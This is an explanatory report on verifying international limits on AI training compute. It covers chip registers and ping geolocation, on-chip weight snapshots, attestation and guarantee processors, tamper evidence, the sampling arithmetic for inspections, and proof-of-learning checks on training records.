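A location check tests roughly where a registered chip is. CSET compared five methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It judged that only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation were good enough. In ping-based geolocation, trusted servers send the chip a message and time its reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because network delays can also slow it.

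Feldgoise told Tavenner that in the more than ten million scenarios his team simulated, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggested that a software-only system would probably cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET expects pings to produce leads that inspectors would then have to follow up.

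The check also assumes that the reply comes from the registered chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key, and report up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests.

The US Chip Security Act would require some kind of location check, but on 5 December 2026 it was still a bill. A House committee passed a version in March, and Congress has been considering the Act as part of the annual defence bill. The committee's version, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism could be a ping or a "periodic" audit. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a periodic audit need not be a surprise, which could matter given the copied serial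 numbers in Allen's testimony.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

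In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as CNA reported in *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026). The same rule bars China from renting large quantities of the chips it is not allowed to buy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

All of these measures serve export control, which requires knowing whether a chip has entered the wrong country. Verifying an agreement between rival states requires knowing which building the chip is in, because the prover would probably hide it within its own borders. Locating a chip to within 1,000 kilometres would help little. The Chip Security Act also covers only chips abroad, so China would learn nothing from it about the much larger stock in the United States.

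### Computing power beyond the register

Tracking only new chips misses those already sold. Shavit wrote in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, that many lacked the security features his design needs, and that governments might not be able to find them all. The stock is now many times larger. Old chips soon become a small share of it, since Epoch AI expects the last two years of shipments to make up a large majority of all computing power, but a small share can still be enough for a prover. If 1 per cent of a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents stayed off the register, those 150,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks. Starting early would narrow this gap, as would setting a deadline for declaring old chips and checking the declarations against sales records.

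Exemptions, such as the one in Shavit's design for chips that do other scientific work, can release chips in the same way. An exemption for one chip in a thousand would cover 15,000 chips, nearly five times the number needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. The figure would depend on how the parties drafted the rule. They could reduce the risk by keeping exempt chips on the register and open to inspection, and by defining AI chips by their performance instead of their advertised purpose. Existing estimates also miss some chips, because Epoch AI counts only those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which supply the large majority of the world's AI computing power.

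Most proposals do not cover consumer graphics cards. About six of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards match the theoretical speed of one H100 at 16-bit precision, so 320 H100s correspond to nearly 2,000 cards and 320,000 to nearly two million. Matching them in practice would take more cards, because the links between consumer cards are slower and Shavit expects a large loss of efficiency in the biggest runs. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether such cards could produce a violation. A verifier could watch for bulk purchases, but Shavit considers any attempt to police people's own computers ethically unacceptable. He accepts that unmonitored hardware limits a scheme to detecting runs above a certain size.

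Slow links matter less if developers learn to train across many small sites with little communication. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such low-bandwidth training to make limits harder to enforce, although they do not estimate how fast it is improving. Under a low limit, the prover might not have to spread its chips widely. The 320 chips in the first row of the table would fit in twenty of the sixteen-chip clusters that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement leaves unmonitored. Each cluster would draw roughly as much power as a few households at peak use, and a search for large buildings would find none of them. A register could reveal the total if it also covered small clusters, identified the real owners, and added up each owner's chips across all sites.

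People can also do harm with a single small cluster. At 40 per cent of peak speed, sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, only a fifth of the draft's main limit. But the draft also forbids further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations, and one unmonitored cluster of this size could pass that limit in about six months. Shavit acknowledges that people could cause substantial harm by adapting a large model in this way. The parties could lower the permitted cluster size, but the verifier would then have many more sites to find.

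Better algorithms widen all of these gaps by reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. If the requirement halved every year, for example, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take an eighth of that in three years, and forty hidden H100s could produce it in three months. The run would be legal if the limit stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the limit must fall over time to keep covering the same capabilities, and that as it falls, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of a scheme to fail. They suggest studying whether restrictions on research could slow algorithmic progress, but do not assess how well such restrictions would work.

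Finally, a register of chips cannot track finished models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each would fit on a single ordinary hard drive. Shavit treats the spread of copied weights as a separate problem that his design doesn't solve. One undetected copy is enough to do harm, so the number of known leaks would be a poor measure of the danger. Tighter security around the weights and checks on data leaving a monitored site would reduce the risk, but neither could recall a copy that had already left.

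## Records made by the chip itself

Once a chip is registered, the verifier knows who owns it and roughly where it is, but not what it has been computing. The owner could leave the relevant run out of a report, so several designs record the chip's activity inside the chip or right beside it, where the owner cannot easily edit the records.

### How a chip takes a weight snapshot

A large network has too many weights for the fast memory of one chip, so the developer splits them into pieces, known as shards, and gives each chip one. A shard is a list of millions or billions of numbers, and the chip updates it after every training step. During a training run, the memory of each chip therefore always contains a current piece of the unfinished model. Shavit proposes to record it like this:

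1. At a random moment, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, pauses the chip.
2. The chip sends a copy of its shard to the server's main processor, which saves it in the prover's own storage.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the shard.
4. The firmware either writes the hash to permanent memory on the chip, which no other program can change, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip stays paused until the server confirms receipt.
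5. The chip goes back to work.
6. Later, the verifier takes the hash and asks the prover for the shard that produces it.

Storing the hash on the chip suits data centres whose owners have cut them off from the internet for security.

The timing has to be random because a prover that knew the schedule could have harmless weights in memory whenever a snapshot was due. Shavit considers having a server that the verifier trusts signal when to take a snapshot instead, which would allow fewer snapshots. But the signal would have to pass through the prover's equipment, and he has no solution for a prover that changes the weights before passing it on.

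His worked examples assume that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, a chip that trains for thirty days has about a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one, while a chip that trains for one day has less than a 10 per cent chance. A thousand chips training for one day would still record about a hundred snapshots in total.

The pauses slow the prover down. Chips in a training run work in step, so one paused chip can hold up all the others. With 100,000 chips, the same rate produces 10,000 snapshots a day, and if each stopped the whole run for one second, the prover would lose about 12 per cent of its computing time. Shavit wants the lowest rate that still leaves a usable record on the chips involved.

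One shard of a model's weights is enough to identify a training run. Even a shard with only a million weights, each rounded to a single bit, could take 2 to the power of a million different values. That number has more than 300,000 digits, so two unrelated runs will not produce the same shard by accident. The values depend almost entirely on the training data, their order, the settings and the random numbers used at the start, so the shard is in effect a checksum of the run's history up to that moment.

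An inspector cannot reconstruct that history from the shard, so the prover must supply a matching training transcript for the verifier to test. If the chip was doing inference, the prover must instead show that the shard belongs to a finished model.

### Signed firmware, attestation and trusted execution environments

A prover that could replace the firmware could switch off the snapshots. Chipmakers already use digital signatures to control which firmware their chips run. The maker signs each approved file with a secret key, and every chip holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. With "secure boot", the chip checks the signature as it starts and will not run a file that fails. For monitoring, chipmakers would sign only firmware that takes snapshots. Shavit points out that Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics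 cards.

A prover could avoid logging by running older firmware, since the maker may have signed versions without it and those signatures remain valid. Rollback protection prevents this by keeping a version number in secure memory and blocking anything older. But a prover could delay updating to the new version until shortly before an inspection. The verifier therefore needs remote proof, well before the inspection, that the chip is already running it.

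Remote attestation lets a chip prove its state to a verifier, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The chip has its own secret key, and the verifier knows the matching public key. The chip measures its state, for example by hashing the firmware it has loaded, and signs the measurement with the secret key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its own keys, because if someone creates a key elsewhere and copies it onto the chip, another copy may still exist outside it.

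A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor where a program can run without the machine's owner reading its data or altering its code. Cloud companies use TEEs to offer "confidential computing" to customers who don't want to trust them with their data. A developer could train a model inside a TEE and give the verifier a signed record of the code and data used. According to Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on such records.

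Petrie and Aarne also note that the developer can still run other software outside the TEE. So although a TEE can help to show that a declared run took place as reported, it cannot show that the chip did no undeclared work. For that, the verifier needs a record that the owner cannot opt out of, which compulsory firmware is meant to provide.

### A separate guarantee processor

Shavit's logging runs on the AI chip, so the verifier has to trust a large and secret commercial design. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose moving the checking to a small additional "guarantee processor". It would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, and everything that entered or left the chip would pass through it. Its design would be public, and its output could be as brief as a signed statement that training a model took less than a certain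 amount of computing.

If each chip keeps a single running total of operations, the same work can be counted twice when chips exchange results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000, but A would add the 3,000 reported by B to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. To prevent this, each guarantee processor in Petrie and Aarne's method keeps a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. It sends the whole list with any data it passes on, and for each chip it keeps the highest figure it has received. With a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes.

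The count is wrong if earlier work is brought in from outside disguised as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor explain such data or that the system delay it. In their example, each run may use up to 10²⁶ FLOP and outside data must wait three months. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP by joining runs end to end would then take at least thirty months.

| | Weight snapshots | Guarantee processor |
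|---|---|---|
| What it records | A hash of one shard, every few days | A continuous account of work and data transfers |
| What the verifier must trust | The AI chip and its firmware | A small processor with a public design, and its access to the AI chip |
| When the verifier learns the answer | After the prover has supplied a transcript and both have tested it | Possibly during the run |
| Main practical cost | Pauses in training | New hardware on the path of all the data |

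The guarantee processor still needs accurate information about the AI chip. If it takes the number of operations from the chip's own performance counters, its count is only as reliable as those counters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that engineers designed them to find faults, not to withstand tampering by the chip's owner. Petrie and Aarne would have the guarantee processor recompute a small random part of the work, and they want it to be fast enough to match one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much going through a second processor would slow the AI chip down.

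Building the hardware into the chip would also be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add it to their designs, and that the new chips would take roughly another three to four years to displace the old ones. An add-on could be ready sooner. They favour adapting the network interface controller, which connects a chip to the wider network, and think deployment could follow within two to four years if it fitted easily into existing machines. But an add-on is easier to separate from the chip, so the monitoring would rely more on the enclosure.

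### Four assumptions behind the records

Snapshots, attestations and guarantee processors depend on mostly the same assumptions. The table lists the proposed countermeasures and the assumption each one protects. A "root of trust" is the small component that holds the keys and checks everything else when the chip starts.

| Assumption | If it fails | Countermeasures | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
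| The secret keys stay secret. | Somebody else can sign false records in the chip's name. | Tamper-evident packaging, physical inspection, keys generated on the chip | A state laboratory may defeat the packaging. |
| The firmware does what it says. | The chip attests correctly but its log is incomplete. | Open root-of-trust designs, approval of updates by several parties, physical inspection | Auditors may overlook a subtle flaw. |
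| The chipmaker is not colluding with the prover. | Every chip of that type may contain a hidden way round the log. | Verified manufacturing, scans of random chips, processors from several makers | The flaw may already be in the approved design. |
| The log covers the right memory. | The hash fixes the content of something irrelevant. | A record of the program that was running, or approval of programs in advance | The check may expose the prover's code. |

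The last assumption is a problem because different training programs keep their weights in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests that the chip also log a copy of the program it was running and where its weights are supposed to be. The prover would later produce the source code, and an analyst could check whether the program stored its weights there. Alternatively, the chip could run only programs that a trusted server had examined and signed, much as Apple's phones run only approved apps. This would catch mistakes earlier, but developers would need approval for every change to their code.

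Losing some keys would do much more damage than losing others. Someone with a single chip's secret key could forge that chip's records, but someone with the key that signs firmware could give every chip of that type a version that logs nothing. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require several parties to sign each update, so that no company or government could change the firmware alone. A chipmaker would still supply the component that counts the signatures, so the third assumption is needed even when the second holds.

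### Physical access

Most commercial security keeps out hackers and other customers, but in compute monitoring the party that might cheat owns the building and can take the chips apart. In 2025, as SC Media reported, researchers with physical access to servers defeated the protections behind commercial attestation, including Nvidia's. AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because it regards physical attacks as out of scope, and Intel (2025) took the same position. This is defensible for a cloud company protecting its customers, but it excludes physical attacks by the chips' owner, which an arms control verifier worries about most.

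In 2023, Shavit assumed that an owner with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its attestation, and relied on inspectors to discover this afterwards. Most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. The inspector would confirm the serial number, read the log, and look for signs of tampering with the logging hardware. A prover that did not want inspectors in its data centre could remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site for inspection.

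Packaging can make tampering with a chip easier to see. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure "tamper-evident" if it doesn't prevent interference but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply. A "tamper-respondent" enclosure responds automatically, for instance by erasing the secret keys when somebody opens it. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking past conduct. A tamper-respondent enclosure is necessary if the hardware has to stop a state that no longer cares about being caught.

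The number of chips a prover would have to alter depends on the design. In Shavit's design, one incriminating snapshot is enough to expose the prover, so it would have to interfere with nearly all of the chips it used. Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly open and edit thousands of chips one by one. Schemes that limit or count the chips in a cluster are easier to defeat. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could join clusters that are supposed to be separate.

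Repairs make it harder to protect chips from tampering. Petrie and Aarne cite the training of Meta's Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which stopped 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected stops. Technicians therefore have to open machines often, and every repair is a chance to tamper with a chip or an excuse for a broken seal. Sealing many chips in one enclosure with some spares would reduce the number of openings, but anyone who got into the enclosure could reach all of them. An enclosure around a modern AI chip also has to let up to 1,200 watts of heat escape without leaving gaps that a tool could pass through.

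*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes monitoring the building as well, with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can view and verifiable records of who entered. These would help an inspector tell an ordinary repair from tampering, but they would not reveal a flaw that was in the chip when it arrived.

### What exists in 2026

Signed firmware, secure boot and attestation are commercially available. Nvidia's H100 has an on-chip trusted execution environment (TEE) and keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. Its confidential computing at first covered only one chip at a time, which made it nearly useless for a large training run. Ansari still listed this as the central limitation in April 2026.

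Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, goes well beyond that. It is a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, and VentureBeat describes it as the first to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, with encryption on every internal connection. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that it would be available in the second half of the year, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported that production had started. A frontier run still needs many racks. At a conference in June, two Nvidia engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), described a solution for several machines, but said that one of the open problems was how to bind separate components together so that nobody can substitute one for another. They also complained of inconsistent implementations and gaps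 in the standards. Aarne thinks missing standards matter as much as missing research, because governments can't require or negotiate over something that nobody has precisely specified.

The parts specific to monitoring are less advanced. Ansari classifies twenty mechanisms and lists both Shavit's snapshots and the guarantee processor as plausible but lacking working prototypes. However, Petrie and Aarne mention an early device that measures a chip's power use, and physical inspection needs no new technology.

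Only parts of the other countermeasures in the table exist so far. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open root-of-trust designs that could serve as a base for a guarantee processor. Nuclear inspectors have long used seals and cameras, though people have learned to defeat some of them. Petrie and Aarne expect that adapting such methods to AI chips would take one to three years. In April 2025 they counted four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest US certification for physical security. All four protect small cryptographic processors, which produce far less heat than an AI chip. Verified manufacturing, in which both sides watch the production of the trusted parts, is still only a proposal.

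A regulator overseeing companies could start with the trusted execution environments (TEEs) already on sale. Petrie and Aarne think TEEs may be secure enough for domestic rules, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them. Between states, they would use TEEs only temporarily, together with tamper evidence, other sensors and intelligence work.

### Whether rival states could trust the same chip

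Suppose an American company designs the chip, and both the United States and China use it. China, as the prover, might fear a hidden function that could leak its models or shut down its data centres. When it is verifying American data centres, it might also fear a flaw that only the Americans know about and could use to hide a training run. A chip that both countries trust has to be free of both problems.

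Petrie and colleagues believe this is achievable. They think rival states are unlikely to find a third party they all trust, but that a device could fill that role if its design were entirely public and every party could monitor its supply chain. The guarantee processor would be far simpler than an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, so states could examine it much more thoroughly. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen finished chips and comparing the scans with the published design. They also suggest running three processors from different manufacturers in parallel and accepting the majority result, so that one corrupt supplier could not falsify a result, though it might still be able to disrupt the prover's work.

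Ansari regards a compromised supply chain as the most serious threat from states, because a backdoor added during design, packaging or manufacture spreads to the whole production run. O'Gara and colleagues observe that hidden changes become harder to find as chips become more complex. Petrie and Aarne concede that states might use their part in the design work to introduce subtle weaknesses, and that it may be very difficult to protect against this with confidence.

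The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s, is a discouraging precedent. It would have given American agencies access to encrypted phone calls. The backdoor was public and officials were supposed to need authorisation to use it, but objections about privacy and security flaws kept it from being widely adopted. Foreign governments have even less reason to accept American assurances, and Ansari expects importing countries to resist any chip that others could switch off from abroad. A chip that only keeps records should meet less resistance than one that can also enforce rules.

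Ansari would require only that tampering leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections, rather than that hardware be tamper-proof. This is a reasonable answer to interference after manufacture, when an altered chip differs from the others. It is a weaker answer to a flaw in the design, since every chip would have the same flaw and every scan would match the drawings. The dispute therefore depends on whether one state's experts can find a weakness that another state's experts have deliberately hidden in a small, public design. Petrie and Aarne propose adversarial testing as future work, and until somebody has done it, a verifier has little basis for estimating this risk. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the question by recording the traffic between machines, so neither side has to trust a processor made by the other.

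## How many chips to inspect

A chip's records can reveal a violation only if the verifier inspects that chip. The verifier can't physically inspect millions of chips, so it inspects a random sample. Shavit calculates how large the sample must be to give the verifier a chosen chance of finding at least one chip that still carries evidence of a forbidden run, such as a weight snapshot or a sign of tampering.

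### The sampling formula

The values in the last column describe a prover with ten million H100s.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Operations in the part of the run that can serve as evidence | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| C | Chips the prover has | 10 million |
| a | Operations one chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| T | Days the prover takes to perform H operations | 365 |
| Tₘ | Days in one monitoring period | 30 |
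| f | Average number of snapshots a chip takes per day | 0.1 |
| p | Chance of detection the verifier wants | 90% |
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be calculated |

The derivation has five steps:

1. One chip performs a × T operations in T days, so the prover needs H/(aT) chips, or about 3,171. Their share of the whole stock is H/(aTC), about one chip in 3,154.
2. Each chip takes snapshots at random moments, on average f × Tₘ = 3 in a monitoring period. The chance that it takes none is e^(−fTₘ), or 5 per cent. The chance that it holds at least one is therefore 1 − e^(−fTₘ), or 95 per cent.
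3. An inspection succeeds if the chip took part in the run and also holds a snapshot from it. Multiplying the two figures gives the chance of success, h = (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)), about one in 3,319.
4. The chance that n inspections all miss is (1 − h)ⁿ. The verifier needs this to be no more than 1 − p, so n must be at least log(1 − p)/log(1 − h). In the example, n is about 7,600 a year.
5. The verifier spreads these inspections over the T/Tₘ monitoring periods, which comes to about 630 chips every thirty days.

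In a single line, the formula is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × (Tₘ/T)

Shavit makes two assumptions that tend to raise the number of inspections. The first is that the chips work at full speed without interruption, although a real run is slower and needs more chips. The second is that every chip has had only one monitoring period in which to take a snapshot, although in a long run most have had several.

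With these settings for p, f and Tₘ, the number of inspections is approximately 2.42 times the number of runs of size H that the entire stock could perform in a year. Ten million H100s could perform 3,154 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, which again gives about 7,600 inspections. The number of inspections therefore depends on the total computing power of the stock and the size of the run, so it stays the same if the prover replaces three old chips with one that is three times as fast. If the stock contains chips of different speeds, though, the verifier should pick chips with probability proportional to their speed. Otherwise the prover could lower its chance of being caught by using its fastest chips, because the run would then need fewer chips.

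The verifier can also choose a different p. Raising it from 90 to 99 per cent doubles the number of inspections, to about 15,300. In the earlier deterrence example, with a gain of 60 and a penalty of 100, a 37.5 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter a prover that would lose its gain when caught. Achieving that chance would take about 1,600 inspections.

Snapshots involve a similar trade-off. If each chip took a snapshot every fifty days instead of every ten, training would lose a fifth as much time to pauses, but the verifier would need about 16,000 inspections under the formula.

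### Why the guarantee begins at 2H

If the rules forbid runs above H operations, only snapshots taken after a run passes H are evidence of a violation. Shavit therefore gives his guarantee for runs of at least 2H. The H and T in the formula refer to the part of such a run after it crosses the limit, when the prover performs another H operations.

Inspectors can still detect smaller violations, but the chance is lower. If they could find evidence of only a fraction x of the second H operations, the chance of detection would be roughly 1 − (1 − p)ˣ. The table applies this formula to a scheme designed for a 90 per cent chance of detection.

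| Size of the run | Share of the evidence available (x) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01H | 1% | 2% |
| 1.1H | 10% | 21% |
| 1.5H | 50% | 68% |
| 2H | 100% | 90% |
| 3H | 200% | 99% |

A verifier that wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run at the legal limit can set H to half the limit, which doubles the number of inspections. The verifier could use a snapshot from between half the limit and the limit to identify which run to follow, though the snapshot would not prove a violation.

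### The published estimate and the current stock

Shavit applied the formula to several past and projected models. One row concerns a projected, larger version of Chinchilla with 280 billion weights.

| Operations (H) | H100s needed for one year | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |

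The paper's caption gives T as thirty days, but the figures fit a one-year run with thirty-day monitoring periods. The verifier inspects between 0.7 and 0.8 per cent of the chip stock each year, however large the stock is.

He then estimated the staff needed to catch a run of this size anywhere in the world. He allowed for several years of growth by assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The formula gives about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check a thousand chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

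The world has now reached the stock that he imagined. By the estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2025. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth in total computing power over a year at 2.6 times. That makes about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, double the figure of 15 million that Epoch AI published in January. Shavit's ten million faster chips come to 30 million. For the current stock, the formula gives these results:

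| H (FLOP) | Inspections a year | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 2,400 | 3 |
| 10²⁶ | 24,000 | 24 |
| 10²⁵ | 240,000 | 240 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.4 million | 2,400 |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI's sales estimates typically have a 90 per cent range of about 1.5 times in either direction. Epoch AI also compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while Shavit counts 16-bit operations. The ratios between chips are usually similar in both formats, but a prover that trains in 8-bit gets about twice as many operations a second from each chip, so it needs about half as many chips and the verifier has to make twice as many inspections. But a run that achieves only 40 per cent of peak speed needs two and a half times as many chips, which makes it easier to find. Together, the two corrections would reduce 24,000 inspections to about 19,000.

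I have some doubt about the figure of a thousand chips per inspector, but an error of a factor of two or three would hardly matter at the higher limits.

Checking a thousand chips a year means inspecting about four every working day, including searching each one for tampering. Shavit thinks this is feasible if provers send their chips to a central site, and he recommends that companies and governments practise inspections to find out what they cost.

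The draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require nearly nine times as many inspectors as the nuclear agency had. To reduce the load, Scher and colleagues would let the verifying body cap how fast chips run and order prover states to switch off chips whose use it cannot verify well enough. Switching off nine tenths of the chips would cut the inspections from 2.4 million to 240,000, although inspectors or approved devices would have to keep confirming that those chips stayed off.

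Two rival states would also need to inspect unequal numbers of each other's chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. For H = 10²⁶, China would need to inspect about 17,000 American chips a year, and the United States about 2,400 Chinese ones.

### Longer runs and larger clusters

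Shavit finds that a prover barely lowers its chance of detection by using fewer chips for longer. With a tenth of the chips, each inspection is a tenth as likely to hit one of them, but the run lasts ten times as long, so the verifier carries out ten times as many inspections. These effects almost cancel. He tested runs up to a hundred times longer, by provers using up to a fifth of their chips, and the chance of detection never fell by as much as 5 per cent. In the case that most favoured the prover, it fell from 90 to about 87 per cent. The prover would also have to wait up to a hundred times as long for its model.

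The opposite approach is to use many chips so briefly that most never take a snapshot. Shavit proves that this never helps the prover. The total chip time stays the same, so the expected number of snapshots does too. A chip that trains for thirty days takes three snapshots on average, but the verifier needs only one of them. If thirty times as many chips each train for one day, the same number of snapshots is spread over many more chips. A sampling rate that would catch the thirty-day run 90 per cent of the time would catch the one-day run about 99.9 per cent of the time. The result also covers a prover that switches to a different group of chips halfway through a run.

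### Runs shared among several owners

Both results assume that the verifier samples from all the chips that might be used. Suppose ten companies have a million H100s each, and each contributes 317 of them to the example run. A verifier that audits only one company, at the rate that would catch the run if it all took place there, inspects about 760 chips a year. Its chance of detecting the run is 21 per cent, because only a tenth of the run takes place at that company.

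Shavit's remedy is to monitor every owner continuously and treat them all as one large prover. Ten audits of 760 chips each restore the 90 per cent chance of detection, and together they inspect almost exactly as many chips as would be needed to sample a single stock of ten million. This is essential for an international verifier, because a government could order its companies to take part in a violation.

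Ownership of AI chips is concentrated, which makes such monitoring easier to organise. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But the verifier can't ignore the remaining owners, because they had nearly six million H100-equivalents between them and the example run needs only 3,171.

Even an honest developer may run its work on chips that belong to several companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of them rented. To audit OpenAI, the verifier would have to sample the cloud companies' chips.

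### When the arithmetic fails

Formula x from the earlier table shows roughly how quickly other failures reduce the chance of detection. If half of the chips in a run are missing from the register or exempt from inspection, inspectors can find only half of the evidence, and the chance of detection falls from 90 to 68 per cent. If all of them are missing, the chance is zero however many inspections there are.

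Tampering that leaves no trace has the same effect. A prover that could disable the logs on nine tenths of the run's chips without the inspectors noticing would reduce the chance of detection to 21 per cent. The effects of such failures also multiply. If half the chips are unregistered and the prover tampers undetectably with four fifths of the rest, only a tenth of the evidence remains, and the chance of detection is again 21 per cent.

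The verifier has to keep its choice of chips secret until the inspection, because a prover that can predict the sample will keep those chips out of the run. Inspectors would save time by visiting a few data centres and checking a hundred chips at each, but this could make them much less likely to detect the run. Suppose the example run fills one site of 3,171 chips, and the prover has about 3,150 sites of that size. With 7,600 inspections a year, the inspectors could visit 76 sites, and would have a 2.4 per cent chance of visiting the one with the run. To get the 90 per cent chance that the formula gives, the verifier must choose individual chips at random from the whole register before planning the journeys.

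The formula still holds for small runs, but it requires an impractical number of inspections. At H = 10²³, the verifier would need about 24 million inspections a year, more than one for each of the roughly 20 million physical chips in the count Koopmanschap and Barten used.

### Falling limits and faster chips

The number of inspections needed grows with the world's stock of computing power. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year and the limit stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP, the 24,000 inspections would become about 420,000 in three years. If the parties also halved the limit every year to keep up with better algorithms, they would need about 3.3 million. Recent sales give little reason to expect the growth to stop soon, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An agreement that also restricted chip production could slow the growth.

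Verifiers may need fewer inspections over time to detect the very largest runs. The highest estimate in Our World in Data's December 2026 data is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With H set at that level, about 2,500 inspections a year would be enough. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, faster than the stock of chips is growing now. If both rates continued and the limit rose with the largest runs, the number of inspections needed would fall by about 40 per cent a year. This supports Shavit's expectation that runs near the frontier will remain detectable with few samples. The trend is less helpful to states that want to hold capabilities at a fixed level, because their limit has to fall.

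Each inspection also creates follow-up work. The verifier can't tell from a shard whether it came from a large training run or a small one, so the prover must keep a transcript of every run that used a sampled chip. At 24,000 inspections a year, with about three snapshots from the last thirty days on each chip, the prover would have to explain about 72,000 snapshots a year, and the verifier would need a way to check each explanation.

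## Checking that a training record is true

After an inspector copies a hash from a chip's log, the prover supplies the matching shard and a training transcript, which might describe a small run on harmless data. The verifier then has to check whether the transcript is true.

The simplest test would be to repeat the whole run. Shavit objects that repeating every run would take as much computing power as all the original training, and that the prover would not want to reveal its data and code. The result would also not match exactly, because small hardware effects make repeated runs diverge. Even a close match might not prove the record true if a second, false history could lead to the same weights. In the crudest false history, the prover claims that the snapshot shows the random weights from just before training began.

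### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only selected parts of a run. They had ownership disputes in mind, where a company wants to prove that it trained a model and did not steal it. Their procedure works like this:

1. During training, the prover saves a checkpoint every k steps. It also records which examples each step used, a signature that fixes their content, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.
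2. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random. If training began from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
3. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each pass through the data.
4. For each selected segment, it loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the k steps with the recorded data and settings.
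5. It compares its result with the prover's next checkpoint, and accepts the segment if the distance between the two is below a fixed tolerance.

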